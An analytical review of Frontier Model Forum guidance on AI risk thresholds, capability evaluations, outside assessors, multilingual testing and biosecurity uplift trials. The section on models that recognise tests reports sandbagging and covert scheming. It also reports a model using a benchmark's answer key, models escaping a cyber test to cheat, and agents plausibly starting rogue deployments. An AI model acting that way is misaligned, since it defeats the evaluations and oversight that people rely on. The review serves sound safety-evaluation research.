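The Forum cited Koessler and colleagues several times in its February brief, and both consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and finally rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. The Forum endorsed capability thresholds in February without asking companies to state a risk limit or use one to help set the thresholds.

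Suppose, in the blackout example, that a developer will accept at most one additional blackout per century because of its model, or 0.01 per year. If 100 gangs try to cause a blackout each year, the model may raise each gang's chance of success by no more than 0.01 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000. Experts then estimate how much help with control equipment would raise the chance by that much, and that level of help becomes the capability threshold.

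This approach lets outsiders see what the threshold is for. A company can also use the same unit for different dangers, so it would notice if it was tolerating ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Because it has set the limit in advance, it cannot easily decide after the tests that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

The permitted increase depends on the assumption that there are 100 gangs. If the true number is 10, the permitted increase is 1 in 1,000, and if it is 1,000, the permitted increase is 1 in 100,000. A company that wanted to release its model could choose a low number to justify a larger increase. Governments probably know more about the gangs than developers do, but they know less about the model. A study with forty volunteers could not detect a change of 1 in 10,000, so any estimate of the increase would rest largely on expert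 judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the final figure.

Later experience has weakened the case for capability thresholds too. The Forum preferred them mainly because developers could measure them more easily, but Anthropic (2026) reported that its predetermined levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. This is strong evidence because Anthropic had published the first framework built on capability thresholds and had good reason to defend them. Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before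 they finish.

Uncertainty about a model's ability carries over into estimates of risk, which need a measure of that ability as well as figures for attackers and defences. It is therefore not a reason for developers to rely on risk estimates instead. A stated limit adds a way to act under that uncertainty. A developer that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can still ask how much harm would follow if it had, and how certain it needs to be before release.

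Researchers have been working on better estimates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want developers to map each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of separate events so that new evidence about one changes the estimate for the whole attack. Both methods make the assumptions behind an estimate easier to criticize, but neither can provide missing facts about attackers.

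The thresholds in use are still mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. For now, the best approach is probably the one Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024, which uses capability thresholds as the trigger and bases them on a stated limit on harm, even if that limit is a rough range.

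### The four questions

| | February brief | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Number | None for any AI threshold | Tens of billions of dollars as an illustration of severe harm, but none for any threshold |
| Named test | None | None; the Forum leaves methods of evaluation to other reports |
| Required action | Closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards | Further assessment and possibly safeguards at the first threshold; a pause or other restriction if the model fails the second |
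| Person responsible | None | Nobody within the company |

The actions in the June report mainly describe what members' frameworks provide for, and the Forum does not instruct anyone to take them. It says that the final decision about acceptable risks and benefits requires public discussion, a wide range of participants and "appropriate governance structures". That is a fair view of who ought to decide, but the Forum does not name a body or a procedure, and METR (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk. Until there is a consensus, whoever approves the release makes the decision.

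The Forum's later work on thresholds covers one domain at a time. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) covers biology, and the February 2026 report covers cyberattacks.

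## The papers on testing models and on outside assessment

The Forum's papers on thresholds left open how a developer should find out whether a model has reached one. Its guidance on testing began in 2024 as a short list of good practices and had become a full procedure by April 2025. Later papers added guidance on outside assessors and on testing in languages other than English.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief of 31 July 2024, is based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member companies. The Forum noted that there was little scientific consensus to draw on. It advised evaluators to consult specialists in the danger they are testing for, to test the finished product as well as the underlying model, and to try both ordinary use and deliberate attack. It also advised them to word each question in several ways,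 since a model may respond differently to a question about an explosive device and one about homemade fireworks, even if both are meant to elicit the same information.

The Forum suggested publishing some of a test's questions and keeping the rest private. Outsiders could judge the test's quality from the published questions, and the private ones would stay out of future models' training data.

Later work supports the concern about small differences in how evaluators ask questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, which could change whether a model passes.

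### The December 2024 taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of 20 December 2024 sorts tests by method and by objective. The examples below apply these categories to the invented developer whose framework covers network break-ins.

| Category | Sorted by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | Method | The model answers a fixed set of security questions, and a program scores it |
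| Red-teaming exercise | Method | A security specialist plays a criminal and tries to get the model to plan a break-in |
| Controlled trial | Method | Half of a group of volunteers attempt the break-in with the model and half without it |
| Maximal capability evaluation | Objective | The developer tests a version without safeguards, using every tool a given attacker might have |
| Safeguard evaluation | Objective | Testers check whether the finished product still gives dangerous help |
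| Uplift study | Objective | Researchers measure how much better the volunteers do because of the model |

The categories overlap. A red-teaming exercise on an unprotected model is also a maximal capability evaluation, and the Forum defines an uplift study largely by its usual method, the controlled trial. The most useful distinction is between testing before and after safeguards are added, because a low score is weaker evidence of missing capability once they are in place. A model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them, and a jailbreak may later elicit the answers.

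The Forum also limits what "maximal" means. It says evaluators should assume a particular attacker, such as a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power to retrain it, rather than one with unlimited resources.

### A capability assessment, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum combined these tests into a procedure in its technical report of 22 April 2025. A capability assessment starts with threat modelling, which the developer uses to decide what to test. In the blackout example, a criminal gang could enter a grid operator's network but had no specialist in control equipment. The Forum calls such a barrier a bottleneck.

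The developer then chooses among three types of assessment, which differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide.

| Assessment | In the blackout example | Time and cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model judged safe | Days, mostly automated | Risk is low if the new model is no more capable |
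| Bottleneck | Compare the model's work on control equipment with a specialist's | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are unclear | Risk is low if the gang would still need the specialist |
| Threat simulation | Ask people without specialist knowledge to disrupt a replica control system, with and without the model | Very resource-intensive | How much the model helps across a large part of the attack |

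Developers can work down the table, stopping once a less demanding assessment is conclusive, though in practice they may run several at once. For the relative comparison, the Frontier Model Forum names benchmarks in use at the time, including LAB-Bench for practical biology research, WMDP for knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, SWE-bench for software engineering and GPQA for graduate-level science. It warns that such lists change quickly as models improve.

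If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, risk can creep up over successive models. The Forum partly addresses this by saying that developers may set in advance a performance gain or a period of time that will trigger a fuller assessment.

In any test, the developer must elicit the model's full ability, which the November 2024 brief did not ask for. The Frontier Model Forum later described keeping versions of a model that rarely refuse, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. Evaluators also work with the people who trained the model and give the model tools and reasoning time that a realistic attacker could obtain. When the model fails, they try to separate easily fixed problems, such as a bad prompt, from real limits on its ability. They may leave a margin for better techniques that users discover after release, or treat the results as valid only for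 a limited time.

Interpreting the results is harder. The Forum suggests comparing novices who use the model with human experts. If the novices do much worse on the key tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the danger becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That would be a poor assumption for the blackout if a half-competent gang could keep trying until something worked.

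A small study can also give a misleading result by chance. In the invented break-in trial, nine people succeeded with the model and two without it. If only four had succeeded with it, the developer's rule would still have put the model over the threshold. But suppose six of the forty volunteers were going to succeed with or without the model. Randomly dividing the forty into two groups of twenty would put three of those six in each group only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, one group would have at least two more successes than the other, even though the model had made no difference. Chance can also hide a real effect, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results.

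Besides separating assessors from developers, companies may separate assessors from the people who make the final decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these decision-makers typically can stop a release or a training run, and formally accept the remaining risk. Some developers also write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. The Forum says this may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. This objection is weak, because a developer could register its plan and then explain any changes.

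### What a cheap test can rule out

A quick test, such as a quiz on control equipment, usually measures something necessary but not sufficient for an attack. If a model gets most of the answers wrong, even after serious elicitation, it is unlikely to replace the gang's missing specialist. A perfect score shows only that the model has the specialist's book knowledge. The specialist also has to work out why a particular machine isn't behaving as the manual describes, which the quiz does not test.

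Biology provides a real case. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by a Washington think tank, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The written test could not show that people would succeed at the bench. (The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not apply to current ones.)

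As models improve, they pass the inexpensive tests, which then can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers reported that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. They added safeguards as a precaution. The Forum's April report allows for this response, which is sensible when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter.

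Ruling out a capability also depends on assumptions about the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, and get past a bottleneck that neither model could overcome alone. They might also work in a language other than English.

### Testing in other languages

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (7 July 2026) gives two reasons for testing in more languages. Safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages, and some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so testing only in English may understate what a model can do. The brief followed voluntary commitments made in New Delhi that February. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues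 (2026) welcomed the commitments as the first of their kind to include a clear, though non-binding, requirement for multilingual evaluations.

The Forum's main evidence is a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automated graders, which are language models, disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. In another exercise, over 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

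This is good evidence that safeguards and graders can fail across languages. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because it shows what models would produce, not how much they helped anyone. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests for CBRN and cyber risks should measure uplift rather than a model's compliance with its rules, and that existing multilingual benchmarks rarely cover these risks.

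It recommends that developers choose which languages to test according to their threat models, and suggests three tiers: full coverage for the highest-priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum safety floor for languages with few resources. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, since an attacker can pick any language. Native speakers with expertise in the risk being tested should design the tests and grade the answers, and developers should not rely only on questions translated from English. Developers should also check automated graders separately in each language, report results by language instead of as one average, and test the model separately from the finished product so they can tell which one failed.

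The Frontier Model Forum also calls for a separate baseline in each language. A model may add little for an English speaker who can find the same instructions with a search engine, but a great deal for someone whose language has few technical pages online. The main difficulty is finding graders, who may need to know the language well, understand chemical weapons and have legal permission to read the questions, because export controls can restrict access to them. The Forum suggests that governments' AI safety institutes bring such experts together, but it does not say which languages developers should start with.

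### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that models might come to recognise tests and behave deceptively, but that unprompted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, did not yet appear to be a significant risk.

Models can now often recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. The scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often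 they do so unprompted.

Models may recognise a test even when its set-up looks realistic. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models could hardly distinguish its test set-up from real use when the tasks were ordinary. When asked, however, two of them could identify tests of whether they would sabotage safety research, probably because of the task itself. Requests for help with weapons or intrusions are likely to be just as easy to recognise as tests.

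A model may recognise a test and still behave normally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness researchers measured. In *SayDo* (2026), which examined models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model suspected that the right response was to refuse but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

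*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. Models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced it, so awareness of the test changed the behaviour that the test was meant to measure.

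Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented figures to show how this could reverse a conclusion. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts up to 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25%, so the model should have failed. More runs of the same test would not reveal the gap, because the test average contains no information about how the model behaves outside the test.

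A simple test for dangerous capabilities could support only one conclusion, that a model with a low score lacks the knowledge. These studies weaken that conclusion, because a model could also score low by deliberately giving wrong answers. They don't establish that current models do this on weapons tests.

High scores can also mislead. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cyber test and broke into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The models clearly had dangerous skills, but not necessarily the ones the test was scoring.

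The Forum's advice on this is modest. In April 2025 the Forum mentioned cross-checking a model's answers, looking for unusual patterns in its reasoning and investigating unexpectedly low scores. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) goes further on reasoning, recommending that developers measure how clearly and faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its behaviour, report the results in model cards as appropriate, and generally avoid training the reasoning to look nice. The Forum accepts that monitoring will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

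Models also sometimes recognize tests without saying so in their written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of one of the benchmarks the Forum had named, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Outsiders may not see the written reasoning at all. The UK institute had full access to it for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish the reasoning, because public attention might push them to tidy it up. Giving outside assessors private access would largely avoid that pressure, but the Forum does not propose this in the brief.

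Researchers have suggested more direct remedies. Li and colleagues want developers to report each test's results together with how easily models can recognise it as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes replaying the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and auditing the new model's next reply. This method is better for testing everyday behaviour than dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary users ask for help causing a blackout. It is also hardest to apply to models that use tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists evaluation awareness among the problems that reduce trust in some assessments.

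### What outside assessors are for

An outside assessor can check a developer's tests or try different ones. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025) distinguishes three purposes for such assessments.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test whose result fell just below a threshold, or examine whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving. In a broader review, the assessor checks the argument from the evidence to the release decision for errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

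An assessor uses its own methods when the goal is robustness. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming. Attempts to break through a model's safeguards also serve this purpose.

Supplementation adds expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design an internal test. This help may greatly improve the test, but it is not an independent check on the result, so a company that announces that outside experts took part should say what they did.

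The Frontier Model Forum leaves most of the conditions to the developer.

- **Access.** Assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. Independent testing usually needs more hands-on use, and a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".
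- **Independence.** Assessors need independent judgement and should be free to challenge the developer's assumptions. The Forum sets no rules on who chooses them, who pays them or what other work they may do for the company. It even allows sufficiently separate internal staff to carry out some open-ended assessments.
- **Confidentiality.** Before they receive access, assessors must show that they can protect sensitive material. They work under confidentiality agreements and strict controls on data, and developers protect training data and model weights.
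- **Publication.** Good assessors report their results fully and are open about limitations, but the Forum does not say that anyone outside the company should see the report. It leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

A developer could thus commission a critical assessment, keep it secret and still act consistently with the guidance. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help an attacker. But that does not explain why a company could not publish the assessor's overall conclusion, or at least state what the assessor had been unable to examine.

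The Forum says outside assessment is particularly valuable for models near or above a threshold, while targeted confirmation may be enough for those far below. But the developer judges how near a model is from its own tests. If those tests understate the model's ability, the developer may also decide that the model needs little outside scrutiny.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which auditors would have deep, secure access, verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The Forum had noted in its report that prescribed standards did not yet exist. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the governments' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since offered guidance to third-party evaluators.

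Companies have recently given outside assessors more access than the Forum asks for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR could not have examined this properly using only public models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments, which are close to what the Forum means by confirmation.

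METR still depends on companies for model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. A company can withdraw voluntary access after an unwelcome result, and the Forum's guidance offers the assessor no protection. This dependence does not show that METR's findings are biased, and an assessor would struggle to test an internal model without its owner's help.

### The missing pass mark

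| Document | Number | Named test | Required action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early practices, July 2024 | None | None | None; general advice to evaluators | None |
| Taxonomy, December 2024 | None | None, only kinds of test | None | None |
| Capability assessments, April 2025 | Rough testing times, but no pass mark | Several benchmarks, as examples | None; developers may add safeguards or test further | A designated decision-maker, whom each company chooses |
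| Third-party assessments, August 2025 | None | None | None; the developer decides whether to involve outsiders | None |
| Multilingual evaluations, July 2026 | Three tiers, with no languages assigned | None | None; recommendations on design and reporting | None |

The April 2025 report comes closest to answering the four questions, since it names both tests and the kind of person who should decide. But the Frontier Model Forum says in the closing section that the report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is concerning enough to require safeguards, and leaves this to future work. Its report on thresholds, published two months later, leaves evaluation methods to the Forum's other reports. A developer that follows both reports will know how to run a careful test and how to describe a dangerous capability, but will still have to choose the test score that shows a model has that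 capability.

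## The biosecurity papers

The Forum has published more about biological risks than about any other danger. Its five papers on them cover how to test a model's biological abilities (December 2024), how much to publish about the tests (March 2025), where to set a threshold (May 2025), which safeguards might prevent misuse (July 2025), and what changes when AI agents operate specialised biological software (July 2026). Much of this guidance depends on whether a model gives significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The largest trial yet of that kind of help, published in February 2026, makes it possible to check some of the Forum's assumptions.

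### Sorting the tests

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological tests by method and by domain. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled studies, as in the general taxonomy it published the same day. The domain is the kind of ability that evaluators want to examine:

- Scientific knowledge means general facts and concepts in biology.
- Scientific reasoning means multi-step research work, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph.
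- Hazardous biological knowledge means the detailed knowledge someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat. It includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down.
- Automated processes are steps that a model carries out itself, instead of telling a person how to do them.

For hazardous knowledge, the Forum divides the creation of a threat into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. A developer can use the list to see which stages its tests don't cover.

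An appendix lists 18 papers, blog posts and model cards that describe or mention biological evaluations. Twelve involve benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies; some use two methods. The Forum does not assign the documents to domains, but its definitions are clear enough to place several, including the LAB-Bench and WMDP benchmarks. In a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. A more recent paper, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating biological software.

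| | Benchmark | Red-teaming | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | – | – | – |
| Scientific reasoning | LAB-Bench | – | – |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | RAND's 2024 study | RAND's 2024 study |
| Automated processes | Lee and colleagues | – | – |

All four domains describe a model's knowledge or actions, and none covers whether a person could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help, which is the subject of the Forum's later threshold. The Forum said it would next map specific threats onto the taxonomy to find gaps in existing tests. Its May 2025 brief partly does this by matching types of tests to worrying abilities, but the Forum has not published a full map.

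### What to publish, and to whom

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but could also help an attacker or draw attention to a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, therefore divides information about tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, main results and limitations |
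| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and an outline of how evaluators enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

Evaluators should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will cause no harm. Many items can move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This exception is sensible because outsiders have the most reason to check a claim of safety, and the evidence for such a claim is of little use to attackers.

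The weakest choice is to put details of model enhancement in Tier 2. Readers who don't know how hard evaluators tried to bring out a model's full ability can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these details to be public, but it did not find enough agreement. It suggests that developers might publish the hours spent or the general approach.

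*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is an independent standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The authors cite the Forum's taxonomy and its work on reporting, and they accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. But a company that withholds such details gets credit only if it confirms that an independent party has received them and that party provides a statement about them, a check the Forum's tiers lack.

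STREAM also asks companies to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In an invented example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score leads to further testing. The Forum's papers lack this kind of pass mark. However, STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the company describes it fully.

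In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports from three Forum members: OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question from a benchmark, which the Forum had asked for in March 2025, weeks before the first of them appeared. None gave full details of how evaluators had elicited the model's abilities, or specified exactly what result would overturn its conclusions. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they invited each company to dispute the findings before they finished the paper.

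Such omissions can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark for troubleshooting laboratory work. It had used a version with one right answer per question. When the test's designers asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version suggested no progress, perhaps because its questions weren't hard enough to distinguish the two models.

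Outside evaluators have begun to publish results themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that an OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. The Forum warns against drawing undue attention to models with inadequate safeguards, but it allows evaluators to name models that are already public. From a refusal rate, an attacker can learn which model to target but not how to get an answer from it, while customers and regulators can learn something a developer might prefer to omit. SecureBio says it will keep publishing independently of developers when this helps transparency.

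### Help for novices and for experts

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief identifies one biological threshold that members' frameworks share, with slight variations. A model reaches this threshold when it can give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat than other available resources can. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". Reaching the threshold should lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, since information alone does not provide a laboratory or materials.

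The brief separates help for novices from help for experts, but it proposes a shared threshold only for novices. Several members also have thresholds for helping people with doctoral-level training, perhaps in a small group or a modest state programme, to make a new or especially dangerous weapon. The Forum says these thresholds may be important, but that there was full agreement only on measuring help to people with little skill.

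Novices far outnumber experts, but each novice needs much more help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that state programmes may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced equipment. It recommends reporting results separately for each group. A developer that tested only novices might find no effect and miss that the model makes a trained team much more dangerous.

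Even where the companies agree on novices, they mean different people. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, which is close to what Microsoft calls a "medium-skilled" actor. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to a "low-resourced" actor, which describes the person's means but not their training. The Forum lists these definitions without choosing one, and also leaves the baseline for comparison open. OpenAI's baseline was the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's was those of 2023.

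The largest gap is in defining the amount of help. Members call it "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must decide for themselves what those words mean. Even "uplift" is ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

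The Forum also says no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends looking at several abilities together, including generating ideas, helping with acquisition and doing research autonomously, but it could not say which combination of evidence would be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Forum on the lack of consensus about what counts as meaningful help to novices. The Forum helped fund the trial it reports and had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

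### From good answers to laboratory work

In the trial, which CSIS also cites, 153 beginners worked without guidance between June and August 2025 on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus from a genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

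Four of the 77 people who had access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

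Other results favoured the models. Of the participants with access to models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis done after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is therefore that models helped modestly, but the trial neither shows that they are useless to novices nor rules out that they double the chance of success.

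Tests on a computer give a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of questions and programming tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, none with a science or engineering background, did the written questions, and another 47 did the programming.

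*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two studies as randomised trials that are best read together. That description fits the laboratory trial better than the study by Zhang and colleagues, who alternated the ten people between conditions in a fixed order. But the difference between the studies' results is too large to come from the method of assignment alone.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks may exaggerate what novices can do. Specialists write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Benchmarks also leave out manual skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not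 getting everything the models could do, even without laboratory work.

Low benchmark scores used to offer some reassurance, but Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. The May 2025 brief was right to ask for several kinds of evidence, but it gave no method for resolving conflicts between them, and these two studies conflict sharply.

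Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each new model. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives as the cost of LAB-Bench. His plan depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

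The trial may understate the present danger because its models are old and some participants used them poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, for instance, though one might have helped them diagnose a failed experiment. The trial also tested only novices. Righetti says trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run but should begin now.

A numerical threshold for "significant" help would also need to be linked to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from models, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This estimate is a judgement and could be badly wrong, but it gives developers a starting point for deciding how much help is too much.

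### One member's definition of "material"

Amazon's framework sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a non-specialist. So that researchers can test this threshold, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define each part of it before measuring anything in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. For biology, the participant must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the field. The hypothetical attack must aim at 100 or more casualties. Uplift is material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

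The researchers divided participants into three groups. One wrote attack plans with a model, one without, and one first without and then with a model. This design separates help in making a plan from help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated some plans written with a model as comparable to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material help only for radiological weapons.

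This is much more precise than the Forum's brief, and other members could adopt or dispute each definition. It has two weaknesses. A written plan may fail in the laboratory, as the other evidence suggests. A developer could also avoid reaching its threshold by running a study too small to detect a real effect. It would be safer to set a minimum study size in advance and to treat an uncertain result as a reason for more testing.

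The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trial involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Because it had no group without AI, it could not show how much either model helped.

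| Study | Participants | Compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | The internet | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | The internet | Biology questions and programming | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-specialists in each CBRN field | Public tools | Written attack plans | Material help only for radiological weapons |
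| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 | A written plan in five hours | Not statistically significant |
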